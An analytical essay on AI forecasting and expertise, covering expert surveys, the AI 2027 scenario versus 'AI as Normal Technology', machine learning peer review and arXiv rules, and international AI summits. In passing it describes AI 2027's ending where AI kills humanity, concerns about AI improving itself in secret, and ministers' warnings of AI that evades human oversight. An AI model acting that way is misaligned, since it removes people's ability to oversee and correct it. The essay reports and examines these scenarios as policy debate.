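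The philosopher Émile Torres raised an objection that is harder to answer, telling reporters that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". BreezyScroll also mentions 2012 research which found that experts' long-range predictions about AI were no better than the public's. Grace and her colleagues accept that their respondents are not skilled forecasters, and their data support the point. Well-founded forecasts should rarely jump by many years from one survey to the next, but the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys and then by 13 years in the next one.

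Some of the forecasts have probably underestimated AI. In 2023, respondents expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades, though these may have been easier than the Millennium problems.

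AI Impacts defends the survey by arguing that it disproves the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried. That argument supports using the survey as evidence of what researchers believe. But a politician who cites 5% or 10% as the chance of extinction is making a claim about the world, and she needs some reason to think these researchers can predict that risk.

### Who pays

Grace answers the charge that the survey is biased to please AI Impacts' funders, without naming the funders. She argues that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to flatter anyone, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents. She writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. Coefficient Giving has made grants to both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute.

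Her argument is a fair answer to the suspicion that she would alter the results. But a donor who worries about extinction doesn't need altered results, because asking about extinction already makes the subject more prominent. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. So whoever pays for the questionnaire has some influence over which of those worries becomes news.

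## Two published forecasts: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Surveys estimate when AGI might arrive but don't describe how. Two forecasts published in April 2025 give opposite accounts of how AI will develop. *AI 2027* is a chronological story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the economy gradually over decades, as electricity did.

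### The story and its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* for the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit in California. Kokotajlo, the project's director, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Lifland ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a master's degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the text" (AI Futures Project, *About Us*).

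Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication. One of them, Gary Marcus, later called it a work of fiction, according to a Guardian report relayed in Romanian by Antena 3 (*Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*).

The project invites donations on the same page but names no donors. Its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, which is both an AI venture fund and a philanthropic foundation. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish news report, Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which then let him keep them. These ties may give the two men a financial interest in AI doing well, which could be a motive for predicting rapid progress but is hardly one for predicting catastrophe.

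In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are good at programming. It uses them to speed up its own research, which produces better agents that do more of the research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", and by the end of the year automated research has led to superintelligence. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everybody in 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

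The AI 2027 team was confident about much less of its scenario than a reader might suppose. The team runs a four-hour role-playing exercise based on the scenario. The exercise starts in April 2027 because, the team writes, that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives after that date.

### What sets the date

The original timeline model extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the level of a superhuman coder. The main technical criticism is that nobody knows what level that is, or whether the trend will keep its shape. The authors thought that successive doublings might get faster, which makes a great difference. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take at most

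4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, whatever its length at the start. With a constant doubling time, the same 40 months would turn a one-hour horizon into about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded both points and called them "huge weaknesses". It added two other ways of estimating when an "automated coder" will arrive, by which it means an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it. One method extrapolates revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. If uplift is now *u*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, an uplift of 20 is

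*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months away.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, which give a forecast of 21 months, or about May 2028. But METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because enthusiasts had avoided the study. Starting from *u* = 1.2 instead of 2 adds a year to the forecast.

The doubling time is no better supported. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The update acknowledges that employees probably exaggerate. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is more cautious than one based on the surveys would be, but it is still a judgement.

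All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his. The authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

### Grading the story

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the story with events and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

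The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within categories first. They also admitted that a graph they had shared in 2025 contained an error. METR's measurements were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve. Anyone who relied on the graph would have thought progress was about a third slower than forecast, even though it was keeping pace with the model.

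In July the team raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from the August grading leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. AI 2027 had predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by then, which had not happened. The forecast's biggest error was predicting a rise in the public salience of AI, meaning how important people rate it against other issues. The survey the team had chosen to measure salience showed no rise.

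The AI 2027 team's dates have moved both later and earlier. Even in April 2025, its model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and Lifland's median was 2030. *AI 2027* used 2027 because it was the single most likely year, though a later date could still be more likely than not. In December 2025 a new model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, as the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029, and he brought it forward to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

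By late November he thought it slightly more likely than not that during 2027 AI would fully automate AI research, a harder task than coding. He said so in a conversation with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Since August, the project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts leave out any slowdown that governments impose, including one that the forecasts help to bring about.

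### The argument for slow change

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published the rival essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, works mainly on free speech. Columbia and the Knight Foundation, a charity that supports journalism, set it up in 2016. The essay's authors have their own stake in the argument, because they had already written a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*, and are turning the essay into another.

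*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into three stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan illustrates them with software in slides of the same title. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation, or application. Diffusion, or adoption, begins when individuals use such tools to make simple apps, and continues as people change their habits to suit the technology. A better model directly speeds up only invention.

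In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move slowly. They also give little weight to benchmarks, which measure progress in methods but predict economic effects poorly. For example, a model may pass a medical exam long before a hospital has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

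*AI as Normal Technology* rejects superintelligence as a basis for planning, calling the idea "incoherent as usually conceptualized". It recommends that governments prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI and rely on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to protect against catastrophic risks. This advice is attractive because it would be useful in many different futures. It would be of little use in the *AI 2027* ending where everyone dies, and the paper's answer is that nobody has described that future coherently enough to plan for it.

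### Both forecasts against 2026

Evidence from 2026 on AI capability has been more favourable to *AI 2027*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which urges people to work on AI risk, but he says his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

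The evidence on adoption is mixed. *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". The economist David Autor suggested that AI executives may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they expected, or realised that promising economic ruin was bad business. But the AI Futures Project says Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, which would be unlikely if adoption were slow everywhere.

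Narayanan told Asterisk magazine that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. By April 2026 that had not happened. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that web browsers with built-in agents had struggled to find users and that OpenAI's shopping feature had disappointed in a trial with Walmart. *AI 2027* had also predicted that early assistants would struggle, so this evidence doesn't favour either forecast.

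Much of the essay is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They also found it "strange" that interest in the essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, since their thesis didn't depend on one model being weak. By the same reasoning, the strong models of 2026 don't refute it.

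The two forecasts conflict directly over what happens inside AI companies. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe affect a hospital or a bank much more than a company using its own model to write its own code, which is where *AI 2027* starts. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool claimed that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If he was right, adoption there took a few years at most. Shortages of computing power and data might still slow research. Erdil doubts that better software alone could sustain an explosion of progress on a fixed stock of chips, and he gives about a 20% chance that such an explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

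In November 2025, members of both groups, including Kapoor and Narayanan, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet but might keep failing at routine tasks until 2029 or later. They also agreed that alignment remained unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should require transparency and independent audits and watch for AI improving itself in secret. A legislator could therefore vote for an audit law without deciding which forecast to believe, but would have to choose between them when deciding whether to slow AI development. In 2026, Kokotajlo's team proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* that governments use global rules to delay superintelligence until 2040.

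### Who read them

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is probably JD Vance, the American vice-president. In a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China, he "appeared" to refer to it, according to Antena 3, citing the Guardian. This suggests at most that he had come across the forecast, because talk of a race with China is too common in Washington to be traced to it. Congressional staffers have engaged with it more closely by playing the project's role-playing exercise, in four-hour sessions of up to 14 people, but the project doesn't report what any of them did afterwards. Within two weeks of publication, *AI 2027* also reached a legal and national-security audience through Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues' podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025).

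"AI as Normal Technology" reached officials and teachers. The World Bank hosts Narayanan's slides on its website, which again shows only contact with the essay's ideas. A course at Aalborg University assigns the essay and tells students that if AI is "normal", Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules. The course applies the essay's wording to a real policy choice, but no ministry is known to have done the same.

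None of these cases shows that a forecast changed a decision. Such a change would be harder to detect for *AI as Normal Technology*, because a government persuaded by it might carry on adapting existing law, as it might have done anyway. A government persuaded by *AI 2027* would have to do something unusual, such as negotiate a treaty, and would leave dated drafts and other records.

### A date and a slogan

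Both groups wrote in their joint statement that far more people had read their work than they expected, but they gave no figures, so the statement doesn't show which had the larger audience. Readers did repeat different things from each. *AI 2027* gave journalists a date, a villain and a forecaster with a record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander opened with Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021 and wrote that he "got it all right", then conceded in the next line that this was not literally true. By June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) was describing the scenario as a prediction that AI agents would beat humans at virtually every task within two years, which presented the authors' most likely year as a plain forecast.

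A forecast date also makes news when it changes. Antena 3's headline translates roughly as "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon". Observer reported the postponement in April 2026, the same month Kokotajlo moved his date earlier. The authors had promised to update in both directions, and each honest revision gave editors a new story, though what they published was sometimes out of date.

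*AI as Normal Technology* sets no date for its predictions, and it spread largely through its title. A legal scholar writing for Jotwell praised the phrase as a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase" for policy specialists and predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". People who hear only the title may take "normal" to mean minor, though the essay compares AI to electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, argues that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to being one of them.

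## Academic conferences, peer review and the routes around them

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on its own website, and a free-speech institute published "AI as Normal Technology". But a researcher who wants colleagues to accept a result usually has to get it accepted at a conference first. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences rather than in journals, and two of the most prestigious are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Their volunteer reviewers also indirectly decided whom AI Impacts surveyed.

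### How a paper gets into NeurIPS

In 2021 authors submitted anonymous papers at the end of May. At least three reviewers assessed almost every paper for originality, quality, clarity and significance, and the authors had a week to reply. An area chair then led the reviewers' discussion and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs checked that area chairs were applying similar standards, and four programme chairs made the final decisions in late September.

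By 2025 the NeurIPS main track had more than 20,000 reviewers. It received 21,575 papers and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The chairs conceded that growth had brought in less experienced reviewers. They also rejected some papers with high scores because an area chair had found a serious problem after the authors' last chance to respond. Letting all authors reply again would have added weeks to the schedule.

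Acceptance rates can be hard to compare because they depend on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR (2026), a third large conference, reported accepting 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions. Authors withdrew thousands of these before a decision, and the rate among the 13,763 papers that received one was 39%.

Workshops are small meetings attached to the main conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, and reviewers considered the quality of the organisers and speakers as well as the science. Each accepted workshop usually issues its own call for papers. A paper "presented at a NeurIPS workshop" may therefore have satisfied only the workshop's organisers, although a reader who sees the conference's name could easily assume that it passed the main conference's peer review.

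### The same papers, judged twice

A conference can test its committee's choices by having a second committee judge the same papers, since nobody has a list of the truly good papers to check them against. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues did this as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021 and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate groups of reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the duplication.

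Their analysis covers 882 papers. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and neither accepted 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed about the remaining 203, or 23%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so if both had drawn lots at that rate they would have disagreed about

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35%

of the papers. The reviewers did better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin.

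The two committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. An accepted paper therefore had about an even chance of being rejected by different reviewers. The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved special prominence, picking 29 and 25 with only three in common. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a smaller version of the experiment from 2014 with similar results, so the conference's growth between the two experiments does not seem to have made its decisions more arbitrary.

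Much of the disagreement was about taste. When the chairs of the disputed papers were surveyed, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses. But one committee rejected four papers for a fatal flaw that the other had missed when accepting them. That is 1% of the 401 acceptances, and at that rate about 23 papers in that year's programme of 2,334 would be fatally flawed. The true number is probably higher, because a second committee misses errors too.

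Acceptance at NeurIPS is evidence that several qualified people found a paper interesting and noticed no fatal error. It is a useful filter, but it doesn't prove that a claim about AGI is true, and rejection is even weaker evidence that a claim is false. Some reviewers may be reading less closely than they did in 2021. Naddaf reported in Nature that Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, judged about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 to be entirely AI-generated.

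### Position papers and the arXiv rule

Many claims about AGI are arguments, with no experiment for a reviewer to check. ICML had a track for position papers, which make this kind of argument, in 2024, and NeurIPS tried one the following year. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 submissions, gave 496 full consideration and accepted 40. The chairs reported an acceptance rate of about 8%, based on the 496, but the rate for all submissions was closer to 6%.

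The chairs deliberately accepted few papers, to give each one more publicity and make it a "springboard for public discussion". They rejected some excellent papers as too specialised for a broad debate. Authors complained that the track was exclusive and represented too few viewpoints, and the chairs recommended a higher acceptance rate in future. The complaint is reasonable, because the chairs were choosing which opinions to publicise by criteria that NeurIPS itself called "more subjective" than usual. Since committees agreed on only three of their favourite papers in 2021, a second set of chairs would probably have chosen a very different set of forty papers.

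In 2026 the track required people to write their own papers and allowed AI only for minor editing. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review for breaking this rule and asked for proof of the authors' own work on another 123. The chairs relied mainly on Pangram's AI-detection software. It flagged none of the permitted uses of AI in their tests, which used only ten text samples.

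Researchers can also post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted these papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, which quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made them "fast and easy to write". 404 Media reported that arXiv would "no longer accept" these papers, a phrase that leaves out the exception for peer-reviewed ones.

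The rule applies equally to a paper arguing that AGI is near and one arguing that it is impossible. But it favors authors who have experiments to report. A company can still post a paper about its experiments without peer review and put its views about AGI in the introduction, while a philosopher who has only an argument must first get it accepted by a conference or journal.

The archive has since tightened its other rules. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in May that authors who post AI-generated text without checking it face a one-year ban and may then post only peer-reviewed work. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the archive received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, the archive limited each person to two submissions a month. A paper with several authors counts only against the one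 who uploads it (The Insider, 2026), so a large laboratory can divide its uploads among its researchers, an option that someone working alone doesn't have.

### What each route checks

| Route | Who checks the work first | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS main track | At least three reviewers and several chairs | About four months |
| arXiv, for a paper with new results | Volunteer moderators, who do not referee it | Days, sometimes weeks |
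| Company report | The company, and any outsiders it invites | As long as the company likes |
| LessWrong, a web forum | Moderators screen newcomers; readers respond afterwards | Often none |

A new model can launch during a four-month peer review. Reviewers who received a paper on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would have reached their decision in October, after OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. A careful reviewer might have objected to the mismatched harnesses in OpenAI's table of Astra's results, but only after the results had made headlines.

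LessWrong has much the same strengths and weaknesses as any fast, informal forum. A contractor's comment there exposed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which a journal would have been slow to publish and probably wouldn't have published at all. But readers vote on posts, which rewards work that regular users already find persuasive. Navaie cites a critic, Williams, who warns that alignment researchers could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas" by conforming in style and deferring to status.

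Peer review may change a paper's conclusions less often than people suppose. Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist, and his colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. The main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of cases, and revisions made them more cautious more often than more confident, according to ПульсХаб. The comparison covered only the abstracts of preprints that journals later accepted, so it leaves out the papers that reviewers stopped, where review may have the most effect.

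### What researchers think, and with whom they work

Researchers seldom say in their papers what they think about AGI, so the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In a March 2025 report based partly on the survey, AAAI's presidential panel wrote that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

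Sceptics often quote this figure, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the extinction percentages. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. Many AAAI members work on logic, planning and other alternatives to large neural networks, and have some professional interest in scaling not being enough. The question was about a method, not a date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035 through a new idea. It is also unclear what counts as a "current approach". Companies have since put far more effort into training models to reason at length, which one respondent might call more scaling and another a change of method.

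In *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

The second figure is more informative, because a connection that depends on one paper in twenty could weaken quickly if a few people changed jobs. Some of the 80% reflects the relative sizes of the fields. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, half of all collaborations would stay within a group, and if one group were four times the size of the other, 68% would. People in most specialisms also write mainly with each other.

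### Should NeurIPS speak for the field?

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that governments need to know what AI researchers agree on and that no institution exists to tell them. Many people produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he thinks nobody has the job of working out an agreed position. He proposes NeurIPS because it drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and has a better reputation among scientists than any summit.

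His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors seek agreement through repeated discussion rather than votes, express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, and record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. For NeurIPS he suggests small trials: a standing working group, a special track for one year, and public debates with surveys of the community before and after the conference.

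He would begin with technical questions, such as which tests of a model regulators should trust and whether a law should apply to models according to the computing power used to train them, as President Biden's executive order did with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Some researchers favour such thresholds, some consider them a poor proxy for risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

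Bommasani expects many colleagues to object that policy is not the conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy and that its peer review already influences what the field accepts. He expects others to say that researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed, and that opponents can often agree on how to measure something. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" later became a good example, when the two sides jointly endorsed independent audits.

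Two other difficulties, both of which he raises himself, are more serious. Critics of the IPCC say that its search for consensus leads it to play down extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS might therefore produce a sound statement about benchmarks and say nothing about extinction, which some readers would take as reassurance.

The other difficulty is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which is also well represented among its leaders and attendees, as Bommasani acknowledges in a footnote. He believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules concern individuals, such as a reviewer who has recently written a paper with the submitting author. NeurIPS can reassign a submission to another reviewer more easily than it can replace its sponsors. The surveys look like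 the safest of his trials because anyone can inspect the questions and the response rate, while a working group would depend on whoever picked its members.

### Meetings that select people

Other conferences select people more than papers, and who attends can matter more than the talks. The nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the dangers and promise of advanced AI, from 2006 to 2012 with backing from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010 and used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became an early investor in DeepMind, a company that builds advanced AI.

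In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received $10 million from Elon Musk for research on AI safety, held an invitation-only meeting at Asilomar in California. Guests included Hassabis, Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The organisers drafted principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One called for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers. Because the institute had chosen the participants, their agreement did not establish a consensus across the field.

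The Centre for Effective Altruism runs EA Global, and its staff choose attendees from those who apply. Coefficient Giving has been the centre's main funder. In 2015 the conference met at Google's headquarters, where Musk, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed AI risk. A movement can reasonably select people for its own conference by their commitment to EA, but agreement among them is then poor evidence of what outsiders would conclude.

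The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the governments' summit there. Russell helped found the association, and the speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both prominent in warning about catastrophe. The association also invites paper submissions, and its name covers both safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller found to be separate fields. Bommasani considered it too new to judge.

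### Closed doors, or a way round them

The complaint that mainstream venues long dismissed catastrophic risk is credible, but individual rejections can't prove it, because NeurIPS rejects about three in four papers. Proving it would require comparing acceptance rates for similar papers on different subjects, and even that would miss people who never submitted because they expected ridicule. The complaint is less credible today, because safety papers appear at all the big conferences and Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, sits on the NeurIPS advisory board.

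The opposite complaint is that safety researchers avoid outside review. Navaie's pilot study supports this, having found no independent verification in ten alignment papers. He also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight research practices. All eight papers scored zero for full reporting, which includes failed experiments and conflicts of interest, and for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also scored zero for transparency.

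But three of those eight papers, all on training models from human preferences, appeared at NeurIPS. They passed peer review and still lacked the practices Navaie wanted, so sending more safety work to conferences would not be enough. His evidence is thin because he chose the papers himself and a second person checked only three. He also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but in his table three of the four groups scored between 0.75 and 1.

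His remedy is a code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failures, and commission at least one hostile attempt to overturn each major safety claim. They could withhold dangerous details if they publicly recorded what they withheld and why. Random audits would catch people who only appeared to comply.

Navaie admits that the code is unvalidated and could slow exploratory work or favour rich laboratories. Because a company that adopted it alone would bear costs that its rivals avoided, he wants conferences to require the code for important safety claims, and funders to set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent results. The funders' part looks easier to start, because conferences are already short of reviewers. The NeurIPS position track missed its deadlines in 2025 because so many reviewers failed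 to finish their work.

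## International summits and expert panels on AI

Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to tell governments what AI researchers agree on. Governments have also been recruiting their own experts. They have held four summits on AI since 2023 and draw on two expert bodies. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first summit, and the other is a scientific panel that the United Nations created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

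### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Hosts | Main text | Signed by | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No government that attended |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended the ministers' session |
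| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU | The US and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and Britain | None of the leading AI powers |

Britain invited about 100 people to Bletchley Park, mostly ministers, company executives and academics. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and focused on remote existential risks from systems built by the companies it was consulting.

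The organisers replied that a small meeting would allow a focused discussion, and that other international bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses. This explains how many people they invited but not which ones. The guest list included well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, so the letter overstated its case. But no trade union was on the list, while Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Alignment Research Center, the safety group from which METR grew, were.

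At the Bletchley summit, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit, a small group of leaders met by video and set innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Ministers at Seoul still warned of severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight.

France invited more than 1,000 people to the Paris summit. The summit's declaration no longer used the word "catastrophic". Its signatories' first priority was wider access to AI, followed by aims such as openness, competition, good jobs and sustainability. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety but added little to it. At the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

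The US and UK gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The Trump administration objected to international regulation of AI, while the British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Headlines about "the US and UK" refusing to sign made it look as if they shared a position.

The New Delhi Declaration is mainly about sharing AI's benefits, through access to computing power, training and uses in science. Its initiatives are voluntary. The United States signed it even though the head of the US delegation said at the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, which suggests that the declaration required little of its signatories.

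People still talked about catastrophe at sessions in New Delhi, but the declaration hardly reflects those sessions. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed testing standards and a regional safety network at one session, and Jaan Tallinn warned there of a "cutthroat race" between the top companies.

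Each host strongly influenced its summit's declaration. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the technology. The number of signatories also grew, and most countries have no frontier AI company. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 where governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The change in the declarations therefore mostly reflects who wrote and signed them, and is poor evidence that experts had become less worried.

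The summits' clearest practical effect came from a company pledge. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below that level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. That timing is hard to explain without the pledge, so it is good evidence that a summit caused companies to publish frameworks, but it doesn't show whether they then built or released any model differently.

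### How the Safety Report is made

The countries at Bletchley commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat, so it organises a review whose evidence includes its own tests, though it does not have the final say over the text.

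Specialists draft the chapters, and the first edition involved people who disagree about the risks of AI. Its writers included Sayash Kapoor, who published "AI as Normal Technology" soon afterwards, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks that fear is misdirected.

Governments participate through an advisory panel, to which the UN, the EU, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the 30 countries invited to Bletchley each nominate a representative. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, members advise the chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. These roles conflict, because an official who has to defend a report at home has a reason to want it uncontroversial. But the nominees have no veto,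 and Bengio published the second edition even though the United States declined to back it.

Outside reviewers from companies and civil society also comment on drafts. When experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion instead of taking a vote. Bengio can also add to the text himself. After the writers had finished the 2025 edition, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and he added a chair's note warning that progress might be speeding up and the risks might be greater than the report suggested. This was sensible, since the report would otherwise have been out of date on publication, but it meant that readers got the newest and most alarming evidence in one person's words.

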